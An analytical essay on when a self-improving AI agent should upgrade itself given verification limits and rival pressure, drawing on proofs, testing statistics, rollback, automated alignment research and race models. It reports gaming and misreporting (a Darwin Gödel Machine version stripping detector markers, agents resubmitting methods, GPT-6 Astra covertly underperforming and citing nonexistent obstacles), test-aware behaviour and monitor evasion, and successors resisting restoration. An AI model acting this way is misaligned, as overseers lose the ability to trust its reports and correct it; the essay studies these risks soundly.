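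A cleverer construction lets every generation use the same system but puts an unspecified number k into its guarantees. When the successor proves that nothing will go wrong for k steps, its maker may conclude only that nothing will go wrong for k − 1 steps. This suits an agent that wants to avoid disaster for a while, but not one that must eventually get something done. Yudkowsky's "procrastination paradox" shows how open-ended trust can fail. An agent that must eventually press a button proves that its successor will press it, so it doesn't press the button itself. Each successor reasons the same way, and the button is never pressed.

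An agent can also accept a high probability that an upgrade is safe instead of requiring proof. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with noticing that the Löbian obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason probabilistically, and it sketches conditions under which agents that maximize expected utility would keep their properties from one generation to the next. A commenter on the forum post *Seeking collaborators* had lost interest in the older approach because these results seemed strong enough and their solutions less suspicious. But some doubt remains at every upgrade, and the risk accumulates. If each upgrade carries a 0.1 percent chance of ruin, an AI that upgrades itself a thousand times has a 63 percent chance of ruin.

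Researchers disagree about how much the obstacle matters in practice. Programmers routinely prove useful facts about particular programs, although no method can do this for all programs, and the difficult cases seldom come up in their work. But an agent planning a very long series of changes needs far more confidence in each one than ordinary judgment gives, and probably only proof can provide that. Either way, a longer lead doesn't remove the obstacle, because extra time can't help an agent find a proof that doesn't exist.

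### What a clean test record is worth

Most engineers test things instead of proving them safe, and an AI could do the same with a successor. Suppose it runs n independent trials and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the rate at which this chance drops to 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

By the statistical rule of three, 3,000 trials without a failure put an upper bound of 3/3,000, or 0.1 percent, on the successor's failure rate. If the true rate were higher, there would have been less than a 5 percent chance of seeing no failures.

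Extra time lowers the bound, but at a falling rate. An agent that can run 1,000 trials a day reaches 0.1 percent in three days, but it needs 300 days to reach 0.001 percent and more than eight years to reach 0.0001 percent. Halving the bound requires doubling the total testing time. If a flaw shows only in projects that take two days, and the agent can run 100 of them at once, the 3,000 trials needed to reach 0.1 percent take 60 days instead of three.

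The bound applies to each trial. With a bound of 0.1 percent, a successor could still fail about a thousand times in a million tasks, which offers little reassurance if one failure is enough to ruin everything.

A bigger difficulty is that the rule covers only situations like those in the tests. Suppose 1 percent of the situations the successor will meet are unlike any in the tests. It might fail in all of these, so after 3,000 clean trials the bound on its overall failure rate is about 1.1 percent, and after three billion it is still 1 percent. The most important new situation may be one that nobody can stage convincingly, in which the successor really is strong enough to ignore its maker.

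A successor might also behave differently when it recognises a test. If it recognises nine tests in ten and behaves well in those whatever its goals, only 300 of the 3,000 trials are informative, and the bound rises to 1 percent. If it recognises all of them, the trials provide no evidence about its goals. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports more signs of evaluation awareness than in its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. The newer model was also better, at least in some tests, at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports a similar trend at Anthropic, where Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. Neither finding means that the models behave badly when unobserved. But a tester who relies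 on reading outputs learns less from each trial than a year ago, and Lindsey's team is working on methods that inspect a model's internal activity directly.

Finally, the trials have to be independent. Suppose five reviewers each miss a dangerous flaw 20 percent of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, all five miss it about once in 3,000 cases. If they share a blind spot that hides the flaw in 5 percent of cases, all five miss it at least 5 percent of the time, and adding a hundred reviewers with the same blind spot would not lower that 5 percent. AI reviewers are especially likely to share blind spots. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* points out that research agents share weights, training processes and data, so their errors are correlated. If an AI uses a thousand copies of itself to check its successor, they will be no better at catching some flaws than a single copy.

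### Small steps and the way back

An agent that can't rule out failure beforehand can try to make failure survivable. It could upgrade in small steps, give each new version only minor work at first, and keep the old version ready to take over.

Splitting an upgrade into small steps makes it safer only if mistakes are caught between steps. Ten steps that each carry a 1 percent risk of ruin have a combined risk of 9.6 percent, about the same as one large step with a 10 percent risk. If the old version notices four out of five failures and can undo them, the total falls to about 2 percent. Extra time helps because some failures take months to show.

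But a successor whose goals have drifted has reason to resist restoration, so the old version must be able to undo the change even if the successor resists. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, on the book website If Anyone Builds It, compares such changes to drug addiction, where some people take a step they would once have regretted and then can't or won't turn back. It argues that an AI repairing its own flaws will go by its current idea of what a flaw is, so it may see nothing to repair.

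The best argument for small steps is that a version only slightly more capable than its predecessor is easier to overrule, particularly if the predecessor still controls the computers the new version runs on. But if each version checks only the next one, the goals can drift a little each time without anybody noticing, and end up far from where they began. The agent could keep the original version as the judge throughout, but the capability gap between the judge and the newest version would grow with every step.

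The Darwin Gödel Machine, which researchers at the University of British Columbia and Sakana AI built in 2025, shows how well rollback can work when the successor cannot influence it. It keeps Schmidhuber's idea of a program that rewrites itself but replaces the proofs with tests. An AI coding agent proposes a change to its own code, the new agent attempts a set of programming problems, and the system stores working versions in an archive from which later rounds can start. The score on SWE-bench, which tests agents on real software problems, rose from 20 to 50 percent. A bad change wasted only one round, because the agents did not control the archive or the tests and the older versions were always available.

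The tests were less reliable than the archive. When the researchers set the system to stop agents from pretending to have used tools, one version got a perfect score by removing the markers that the detector looked for. The design also relies on the assumption that an agent that is good at the test problems is good at improving itself. This assumption is reasonable when both are coding tasks, but much less so elsewhere. Later systems also let the agent rewrite the previously fixed procedure that produces the changes, but they still use test scores to judge what counts as better. Because the language model underneath the Darwin Gödel Machine stayed the same, the experiment provides little evidence about upgrades that could change an AI's goals.

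### AI systems that do the checking

Experiments in which AI systems do alignment research bear more directly on that question. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had teams of five agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, try to reduce ten failures in a small open model, one at a time. The failures included deception, sycophancy and power-seeking. The agents read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes, saw the score and tried again, for up to 48 hours. A separate program scored the results, and the researchers kept one benchmark per failure hidden from the agents.

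Scores rose on all ten failures as the agents worked longer. The best methods closed 96 percent of the gap between the original model and a perfect score on reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success), 82 percent on deception, 41 percent on power-seeking and 26 percent on sycophancy. They also worked on the hidden benchmarks and on models up to 4.7 times larger. On the seven failures for which 28 experienced safety researchers had submitted ideas, the agents beat the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. This comparison favors the agents, because the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts.

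In another of their experiments, Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to align an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had so far received only part of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 tested over 50 solutions, and the best closed 65 percent of the safety gap, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released after full training. An earlier project reached a similar result on a narrower problem. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had agents look for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, which is roughly the position of an AI that trains its own successor. Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers* reports that after the agents had worked a combined 800 hours, at a cost of about $18,000, the resulting model had closed 97 percent of the gap with a model trained on correct answers.

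So a few days of work by current AI systems substantially lower the risk of measurable failures. This is the best available evidence that extra time makes upgrades safer, but it has clear limits. Sonnet 5 optimized for the same kind of audit that produced its final score, the score covered only the ten chosen failures, and nobody checked whether the gains would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

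Some agents also cheated. Chen and colleagues flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent. In 26 of them, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. Such retries invalidate a statistical bound, because an agent that repeats a test until it passes will always end up with a pass. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, which describes three projects at Arcadia Impact, found that models told to raise a score sometimes cheat brazenly, and that it is hard to predict when. Each project produced a couple of hundred batches of dense, jargon-filled changes, and researchers who looked through them often formed wrong impressions.

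The larger worry is failures that have no benchmark, because the agent must decide what to investigate, and current models seem poor at this. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could choose the better of two AI safety research proposals, using 92 pairs on which experienced researchers had clear preferences. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60 percent of the time. The estimated rate for other humans was 77 percent, and guessing would give 50 percent. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the strongest models on general tests of agentic work. With so few pairs, each score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points, so the ranking of models is unreliable. Still, skill at agentic work doesn't seem to be enough to make a model good at judging research proposals.

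An AI might also do the work badly without admitting it. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra completed about 10 percent of the graded items in coding tasks presented as safety research, but about 16 percent in matching tasks presented as capabilities research. Instructing the model to be careful made the gap 50 percent larger. According to a passage thezvi quotes in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, the model had abandoned working solutions and reported nonexistent obstacles in the real sessions that prompted the study, mostly without any visible decision to do so. A researcher whom thezvi quotes thinks the model may simply have judged the tasks dubious and avoided refusing openly. Whatever the cause, an hour of such a model's work improves safety less than it appears to.

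*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that AI agents could produce a catastrophically misleading case for a system's safety even if none of them is trying to. When nobody can easily check an answer, undetected errors build up and make the conclusion look better supported than it is. For an agent with a long lead, this would be worse than learning nothing, because its estimate of the upgrade's risk would fall over the years while the actual risk stayed the same, until it was confident enough to go ahead with the upgrade.

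Fixing known failures may also prevent unknown ones, depending on how well alignment training carries over to new situations. The results on the hidden benchmarks are encouraging, but each benchmark tested for the same failure the agents had been working on. Lindsey writes that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. If that remains true of more capable systems, much of the risk is in situations the tests don't cover.

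### Three ways the risk could change

The value of a lead depends on how the risk changes over time. Three hypothetical cases illustrate this for an upgrade that carries a 10 percent risk today. In the first, the risk halves every year. In the second, no available method can reduce 4 percentage points of the risk, and the other 6 halve every year. In the third, verification does not reduce the risk at all.

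| Years of verification | Falls steadily | Falls to a floor | Does not fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 5% | 7% | 10% |
| 2 | 2.5% | 5.5% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.3% | 4.2% | 10% |

If the risk falls steadily, each extra year of lead helps, but less than the year before. The first year removes 5 percentage points of risk and the fifth removes about 0.3. An agent with enormous stakes might still wait for decades if it had no rivals. An agent with rivals has to weigh each year's gain against the overtaking rate, which is the chance per unit of time that a rival takes the lead permanently.

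If the risk has a floor, a two-year lead gives the agent most of the risk reduction that any lead could. After that, it can accept a risk of about 4 percent, give up the upgrade, or look for a new kind of verification that would lower the floor. Present evidence fits this curve best. Work can reduce known failures, but failures that nobody has thought to measure, or that appear only outside tests, set a floor of unknown height. Better interpretability or a successor design simple enough for proofs could lower it. A long lead would then be valuable mainly because it gives the agent time for such research, whose results are much harder to predict than those of another month of testing.

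Chen and colleagues suggest a reason the floor might rise with each upgrade. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each took half an hour, but the failures of more capable systems may appear only over days of independent work. Feedback on capabilities is easier to get, so alignment may improve more slowly than capability. An agent would then need a longer lead for each successive upgrade.

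If extra time doesn't reduce the risk, a lead doesn't help with verification. An agent that would accept the upgrade at a 10 percent risk should do it now, because waiting only delays the benefits. An agent that finds 10 percent too high should refuse, and a secure lead lets it refuse permanently without a rival overtaking it.

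## How much risk is rational when a rival may overtake?

Even when verification works, an agent with rivals can seldom wait until the risk is negligible. A small invented model shows how the agent could weigh more testing against the chance of being overtaken, assuming it can't influence that chance.

Suppose a successful upgrade is worth 1 to the agent and a failed one is worth 0. If a rival overtakes the agent first, the outcome is worth r. The agent's enmity towards the rival is then 1 − r, which is 1 if the rival's success is as bad as disaster and 0 if it is as good as the agent's own. The upgrade risk starts at p₀ and falls while the agent runs its tests:

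p(t) = p₀ · e^(−t/T)

Here T is the time it takes verification to cut the risk by a factor of about 2.7, and h is the constant rate at which the rival overtakes. If h is 0.5 a year, the agent has a 39 percent chance of losing its lead within a year, and the lead lasts two years on average.

### When to stop testing

The agent has to decide whether to upgrade now or test for a little longer. Upgrading now is worth 1 − p, its chance of success. Testing lowers the risk at a rate of p/T. But if the rival overtakes in the meantime, the agent gets r instead of 1 − p, so waiting costs h(1 − p − r) per unit of time. The agent should keep testing as long as

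p/T > h(1 − p − r)

As the risk falls, the left side shrinks and the right side grows. Setting them equal and solving for p gives the risk at which the agent should upgrade:

p* = hT(1 − r) / (1 + hT)

If the risk is already at or below p*, the agent should upgrade at once.

The product hT measures how fast the rival is relative to verification. When hT is close to 0, verification is much faster, and the agent waits until the risk is very low. When hT is very large, p* approaches 1 − r, so an agent should never accept a risk greater than its enmity, 1 − r. For example, an agent that values its rival's success at 0.7 should refuse any upgrade with a risk above 30 percent, however close the rival is, because losing the race would be better.

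The following results are for an agent that starts with a 50 percent risk and has a T of one year.

| Overtaking rate per year (h) | Value of a rival's success (r) | Time the agent waits | Risk it accepts | Chance that a rival overtakes first | Chance that the agent succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | None | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 5 months | 33% | 18% | 54% |
| 0.1 | 0 | 20 months | 9% | 16% | 77% |
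| 0.01 | 0 | 3.9 years | 1% | 4% | 95% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 13 months | 17% | 42% | 48% |

An agent under heavy pressure gains little from waiting. At a rate of 0.5, the best possible timing raises its chance of success by only 4 percentage points over upgrading at once, compared with 45 points at a rate of 0.01.

The agent in the last row has the same rival as the agent in the second row but half the enmity, and it waits more than twice as long. Waiting makes it slightly less likely to succeed than upgrading immediately would, but lowers the chance of ruin from 50 to 10 percent. The agent prefers this because it regards losing to the rival as only half as bad as ruin.

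The lower an agent's initial risk, the weaker its rival must be for the agent to wait at all. If the initial risk is 10 percent and r is 0, waiting is rational only when the overtaking rate is below 0.11 a year, which means an average lead of more than nine years. The first months of testing can't remove much risk because the risk is already low, and the agent has more to lose if a rival gets ahead.

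### Measuring a lead against verification

Some leads are more predictable. Suppose the agent knows that no rival can catch up for a time L, that one will do so immediately afterwards, and that delay has no other cost. It should then test until just before the deadline. To reach a risk of q, it needs a lead of

L = T · ln(p₀/q)

If T is one year, a risk that starts at 50 percent falls to 1 percent after 3.9 years, and each further factor of ten takes about 2.3 more years. A three-month lead brings the risk down to 39 percent, a one-year lead to 18 percent and a two-year lead to 7 percent.

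An agent that knows how long its lead will last can take much less risk. With a guaranteed lead of 3.9 years, it can get its risk down to 1 percent. If its lead lasts 3.9 years only on average, and a rival could overtake on any day, it should upgrade after about 11 months and accept a 20 percent risk. Waiting for 1 percent would then be rational only with an average lead of about a century. Most real leads are probably between these two cases, since a leader can often see roughly how far behind its rivals are but can't rule out a surprise.

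In both versions, the length of a lead matters only relative to T, the time verification takes to cut the risk by a factor of 2.7. A two-year lead is enormous if T is one month and small if T is ten years. An agent that finds a faster way to check its upgrades can therefore be more cautious without a longer lead. Once a lead is long enough to make waiting worthwhile, the risk the agent should accept falls gradually as the lead grows, without a further threshold.

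### Waiting under a fixed threat to life

Bostrom's working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), which compares superintelligence to risky surgery, derives a rule of the same form, with ordinary mortality in place of the rival. People can expect to live another 40 years on average, or 1,400 if superintelligence goes well. Setting h to the yearly death rate of 1/40 and r to the ratio 40/1,400 turns the formula for p* into Bostrom's.

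If the initial risk is 50 percent and safety work removes 5 percent of the remaining risk each year, Bostrom's formula recommends launching after about nine years, at a risk of 32 percent. The agent in the table that faces an overtaking rate of 0.5 accepts almost the same risk after five months. The overtaking rate is 20 times the mortality rate, but verification also reduces risk about 20 times as fast as the safety work does, so hT is about 0.5 in both cases.

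Bostrom finds that both very fast and very slow safety progress favour an early launch, because fast progress soon makes the risk low and slow progress gives people little reason to wait. The same pattern appears when a rival may overtake. If the overtaking rate is 0.5, the initial risk is 50 percent and r is 0, an agent with a T of two years shouldn't wait at all. With a T of six months it should wait 5.5 months, and with a T of one month it should wait 2.5 months, then upgrade at a risk of only 4 percent. A short wait can therefore reflect either recklessness or excellent verification.

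Bostrom also considers safety progress whose speed changes over time. Once researchers can study the finished system, he expects weeks or months of rapid progress, then about a year of slower but still fast progress, and eventually very little. Under many settings of his model, the best policy is then to pause for months or a few years between building the system and deploying it. In some cases, it is even best to finish the system sooner to leave more time for testing it.

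Even a short lead could be valuable if its holder saves it for when delay reduces risk fastest. If T is two months during the initial burst, using a three-month lead at that point cuts a 50 percent risk to 11 percent, compared with 39 percent if T is a year. Bostrom writes that it is currently unclear which developer is ahead, and that any lead is a few months.

### A one-year lead in numbers

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models the case of a known lead in more detail. A regulator promises that the chance of catastrophe will never exceed about 5 percent a month, and that no stage of AI development will come more than 12 months late, since a rival would need about that long to catch up. Development at full speed takes 18 months, so the final model must be ready within 30 months. Without any safety work, it would be about 57 times too dangerous.

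Reducing the danger by a factor of 57 takes nearly six halvings. If a lab puts all its computing power into safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the full reduction takes at least 17.2 months. That fits within the 30 months, but if safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes, it would take too long and no plan could keep both promises.

Gan also describes a plan that works if productivity is at least 69 percent of the assumed value. The lab spends the first 12 months entirely on safety research, then follows its original development path a year late. Its computing power has quadrupled by then, so development takes an eighth of its computers instead of half, and the lab uses the rest to continue safety research. The total risk of catastrophe is 2 percent at the assumed productivity and 8 percent at the lowest workable productivity, compared with 75 percent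 at full speed. Customers get no service until development is complete.

These numbers depend on rough judgments. Gan takes them from *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The paper suggests, as an example, that careful regulation might reduce the risk of AI takeover from 75 to about 40 percent without the United States losing its lead over China. Gan sets the productivity of safety research so that a one-year pause has this effect. He also cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates of the risk are only 5 to 10 percent. The model is therefore better evidence about how the quantities are related than about their size.

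One of those relations agrees with the simple formula, in which the lead an agent needs is proportional to T. If Gan's lab slows down only as much as the safety limit requires, it uses 12 months of its lead at the assumed productivity, 25 months at half that productivity and 52 months at a quarter. The lab normally uses 5 percent of its computing power for safety, which corresponds to a T of about a year. Using all of it, 20 times as much, shortens T only to a little over four months.

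Gan and Bostrom disagree about when to pause. In Gan's main scenario, pausing right at the start works best, because half the danger comes from running the current model, which becomes more dangerous as development proceeds. A later pause does meaningfully better only if both stronger models make safety research more productive and early findings become outdated. Human developers must worry about the danger from the current model, but an AI that is satisfied with its own goals does not regard its present self as a threat to them. For such an AI, Bostrom's advice to save the lead until the successor is finished seems to fit better, as long as the AI can keep the successor switched off or contained while testing it.

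A higher starting risk also changes the answer. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models two states racing to build AI, where deployment without any safety research almost guarantees failure. The paper leaves the best waiting time to future work, but the simple rule gives one. An agent that starts at a risk of 100 percent should always wait for a while, because p* is always below 1. Even with an overtaking rate of 1, a T of one year and an r of 0, it should test for about eight months, until the risk has halved.

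### When the assumptions fail

**The risk may have a floor.** A floor hardly changes how long an agent should wait, but it leaves much more risk when the agent upgrades. With the floor of 4 percentage points from the earlier example, the agent facing an overtaking rate of 0.01 stops waiting only about two weeks sooner, but it upgrades at a risk of 5 percent instead of 1 percent.

Expert guesses fit this pattern better than a decline at a constant rate. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) puts the risk of AI takeover at 75 percent with almost no dedicated effort and at 7 percent under a plan with strong international cooperation and ten years for safety work. If the AI Futures Project's reduction from 75 to 40 percent in about a year continued at the same rate, ten years would lower the risk to about 0.1 percent. The comparison is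 rough because Greenblatt's plans also differ in political support, but it suggests that a tenfold longer lead would reduce the risk much less than a constant rate of decline would.

**The rival's own upgrade may fail.** The effect on the agent depends on who the failure harms. Take the agent that values its rival's success at 0.5 and waits 13 months, and suppose the rival's upgrade has a 40 percent chance of failing. If a failure ruins only the rival, the effective overtaking rate drops from 0.5 to 0.3, and the agent should wait almost 18 months. If a failure ruins everybody, a rival that gets ahead is worth only 0.3 to the agent on average, and the agent should wait just 9 months. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of technology races between states, concerns this kind of shared risk. When the risk is shared, a reckless rival gives the agent a reason to hurry, even if the agent's own upgrade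 is also dangerous.

A rival may speed up while the leader waits, because it could use the time to steal what the leader has already built. Suppose the overtaking rate starts at 0.1 a year but rises by 0.5 each year as secrets leak. The agent should then upgrade after 7 months at a 28 percent risk, instead of after 20 months at 9 percent.

A pause can also slow rivals, because a leader that stops advancing gives them less to copy. The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads China in raw capability by 4 to 8 months. It thinks China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, since much of China's progress comes from American algorithms and from training on the outputs of American models. In the example with a T of one year, a 4-month lead leaves a risk of 36 percent and a one-year lead leaves 18 percent. The group also points out that American companies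 can't yet protect their models from state-backed thieves. A leader that used a pause to improve its security might come out with a larger lead.

**The agent may misjudge its situation.** Overestimating a rival leads to haste, and *Information Hazards in AI Races* notes that this mistake can make a competitor invest too much in capability. If the true overtaking rate is 0.1 but the agent believes it is 0.5, its chance of success drops from 77 to 64 percent. The opposite mistake is slightly worse. An agent that believes the rate is 0.1 when it is really 0.5 waits so long that its chance falls from 54 to 39 percent, which is lower than if it had upgraded at once.

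With a strong lead, an agent loses little by misjudging the size of the initial risk, provided it is right about how fast the risk falls. At an overtaking rate of 0.01, an agent that thinks its initial risk is 25 percent when it is really 50 upgrades about eight months too early, which lowers its chance of success by less than half a percentage point. Overestimating how fast testing reduces the risk is much more harmful. If the agent believes that T is one year when it is really four, it upgrades after 3.9 years, when it thinks the risk is 1 percent but the true risk is 19 percent. Its chance of success is then 78 percent, compared with 87 percent if it had waited about ten years.

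An agent that doesn't know its risk should base how long it waits on test results. Bostrom models an agent that considers seven initial risks from 1 to 99 percent equally likely and runs occasional tests. The probability of failing each test equals the true risk at the time. If the risk were still at its initial level, a single pass would lower the average estimate from 50 to about 20 percent, and a single failure would raise it to about 80. Under the best policy, the agent launches early after a series of passes and late after a series of failures. This works only if the successor can't recognise the tests.

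**Better tests may arrive soon.** The rule compares upgrading now with waiting one more moment, which is enough when the benefit of waiting only shrinks over time. But suppose an agent facing an overtaking rate of 1 per year expects a new testing method in three months that will cut its risk from 50 to 5 percent. Under the rule, it would upgrade immediately and have a 50 percent chance of success, whereas waiting for the new method would give it a 74 percent chance.

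**The rival may respond to the leader.** All these calculations treat the risk from the rival as fixed, but real rivals watch the leader and adjust their own speed. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two competing firms and describes a leader that races to a chosen distance beyond what is safe, then pauses until either safety research or its rival catches up.

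## How large must a lead be when rivals can also cut corners?

If the leader slows down to test its upgrade, a follower can skip its own tests and overtake it. How large a lead the leader needs therefore depends on how much ground a follower could gain by being reckless, and on whether the follower would accept the risk.

The best-known model of this problem is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016). The model describes teams of developers racing to build the first AI, but the reasoning also applies to AIs racing to upgrade themselves.

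### Trading safety for speed

Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full precautions). The team with the highest score, c − s, finishes first. Its AI then works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between them.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only with a safety just below s − D, so winning is worth about s − D to it. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The follower is indifferent when

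s − D = s(1 − e), which gives s = D/e

The leader chooses a safety of D/e, its lead divided by the enmity, because the follower would overtake it if it were more careful, and it would run extra risk without any benefit if it were less careful. Once its lead is at least e, it chooses full safety. A leader ahead by 0.3 chooses a safety of 0.3 if the enmity is 1, and 0.6 if the enmity is 0.5. If the teams are exactly level, each undercuts the other until neither takes any precautions, however small the enmity.

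In this race, a lead of 1 gives a team the same advantage as abandoning every precaution. Suppose a project takes 18 months with full precautions and 12 months with none, and each increase in safety adds a proportional amount of time. A lead of 1 then equals six months. The leader needs a six-month lead to be fully careful if the enmity is 1, and a three-month lead if it is 0.5.

If full safety requires the 12-month delay in Gan's plan, the AI Futures Project's estimate of a 4-to-8-month American lead over China corresponds to a lead of 0.33 to 0.67 in the model. With an enmity of 1, the leader would choose a safety level in the same range. The comparison is loose, because Gan's lab has a 25 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe even at full speed, while a team without precautions in the model has none. The model also assumes that enough precaution removes all the risk, so it is too optimistic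 if some risk remains whatever precautions a team takes.

The result depends on disasters harming everybody. Suppose instead that a failed upgrade ruins only the agent that makes it, and the other agent can then upgrade safely. Letting the leader go first is worth 1 − es to the follower, because the follower loses e only if the leader succeeds. Going first is worth 1 − e(1 − s + D). The two are equal when s = (1 + D)/2, at any level of enmity. Level rivals then choose a safety of 0.5 instead of 0, because each benefits if the other fails. But full safety now requires a lead of 1, even when enmity is low.

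A more serious limitation is that play ends when somebody builds the first AI. In the example with a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety of 0.3 and the follower 0, which makes their scores equal. The leader has used its whole lead on precautions and wins only because the follower doesn't want to go any lower. That doesn't matter if the contest is over, but a self-improving AI may immediately face another upgrade with a rival close behind. If it needs a lead of 1 for each of five upgrades, and succeeding at one doesn't increase its lead over the rival, it needs a lead of 5 at the start.

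### What the rivals know

Armstrong and colleagues also ask how the danger changes with what the teams know. They draw each team's capability at random from 0 to a maximum, µ, with every value equally likely. One example has two teams, an enmity of 1 and a µ of 2.

If the teams know nobody's capability, including their own, they all choose the same safety level, s. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount x raises its chance of winning by x/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But it also adds x to the risk of disaster in the half of races it would have won anyway. The two effects balance when s = µ/(2e), which is 1 here, so both teams are fully careful.

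If each team knows only its own capability, its best choice of safety level is half that capability. A team with a capability of 0.5 chooses a safety level of 0.25, and a team at the top of the range is fully careful. If all capabilities are public, the leader's safety level equals its lead, up to a maximum of 1. Averaging over all possible capabilities gives the risk of disaster. The table also shows the results for lower enmity and for five teams.

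| What the teams know | Two teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Their own capability | 33% | 19% | 67% |
| Everybody's capability | 42% | 23% | 67% |

Here, the race is more dangerous when teams know each other's capabilities. When capabilities are private, only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team wins only if its rivals are weak too. When capabilities are public, even two very strong teams will take large risks if they are closely matched. But the effect reverses when enmity and µ are both 0.5; the risk is then 67 percent with public capabilities and 78 percent with private ones.

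Large leads are also rare in this model. In a quarter of two-team races, the best team leads the second by at least 1, but with five teams this happens in only about 3 percent of races. Other work also suggests that more competitors mean less caution. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a recent model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which splitting an industry among more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources toward speed.

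### When luck plays a part

In Armstrong's model the higher score always wins, so a tiny cut in safety can decide a close race. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. The leader's chance of winning becomes

1 / (1 + exp(−m × difference in scores))

where m is the "decisiveness" of the race. A team whose score is 0.3 higher wins 65 percent of the time if m is 2, 82 percent if m is 5, and 95 percent if m is 10. As m grows without limit, the leader's safety becomes D/e, as before.

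Solving their equations for two teams that know each other's capabilities, with an enmity of 1, gives these risks of disaster:

| Decisiveness (m) | No lead | Lead of 0.3 | Lead of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 6% | 8% |
| 5 | 60% | 55% | 17% |
| 10 | 80% | 71% | 18% |
| No luck | 100% | 70% | 0% |

When luck matters a lot, neither team gains much by cutting corners, and two evenly matched teams both take full precautions. If one team is ahead, the race is slightly more dangerous. At an enmity of 1, a team benefits from its own precautions only if it wins, so a trailing team that will probably lose has less reason to take them.

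In more decisive races a lead helps, and the leader needs about as large a lead as before to take full precautions, 1.03 if m is 5 and 1.11 if m is 10. But its own caution no longer guarantees safety. With a lead of 1 and an m of 5, the leader is almost fully careful, yet the follower still wins a fifth of the time, usually with disastrous results. A leader that wants a safe outcome therefore has to be far enough ahead that a reckless follower can't win by luck, or make the follower more careful.

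Luck also affects whether it is safer for rivals to know each other's capabilities. In one example with an enmity of 0.9, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public capabilities are more dangerous than private ones when m is above about 6, and safer when it is below. They expect races to become more decisive, raising m, as the technology matures and everybody can see what remains to be done. If so, revealing the size of a lead is safer early in a race than late.

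*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) similarly finds that racing gives less of an advantage when the outcome depends more on luck. In its model, two countries each choose between a moratorium on superintelligence and a race in which they accept a safety of 0.85. If they are level and only one races, its chance of winning rises from 50 to 82 percent when technological uncertainty is low (0.1 in the model's units), but only to 54 percent when uncertainty is high (1.0). A leading country that pauses while its rival races is still more likely to win if its lead is more than 0.15, the amount of safety the rival gave up.

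### When the follower gives up

Economists were studying leads, usually in patent races, long before anyone modelled AI races. In a patent race, firms pay for research and the first to finish gets the whole prize. These models include no risk of disaster, so the benefit of going slowly is saving money. But they explain how a follower decides whether to stay in the race, which the Armstrong model leaves out.

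*Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (Harris and Vickers, 1985) models a race in which the winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival. Competition affects the winner's behavior only in the first stage, if at all. Who wins depends on each player's distance from the finish, efficiency in making progress, patience, and how much it values the prize. A lead in distance can therefore be too small to beat a rival that values the prize more. This matters for AI because an agent with unbounded goals might value winning far more than a company does.

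*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) shows that even a tiny lead can sometimes be enough to make a rival drop out. In its first example, a firm's chance of making the discovery grows with its experience. One firm could make a profit alone, but two would lose money if both kept going to the end. The firm that started first will also be the first to reach the point where continuing is profitable even against a rival. The follower can see that it will have to quit then, so it quits now to save the expense, even though it might have been lucky and made the discovery first.

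This argument fails if the follower can jump ahead. Suppose the research has two stages, and a firm that completes the first has a much better chance of winning. A follower that gets lucky in the first stage becomes the leader, so staying in the race may be worthwhile even though the firms can't both profit in the long run.

A follower can also catch up by working in secret. In another of their examples, a firm can advance one step per period, or two steps at more than twice the cost, and sees its rival's choice only after the period ends. If the follower is at least two steps behind, it drops out and the leader continues at one step per period. If the firms are level and close to the finish, both take two steps per period.

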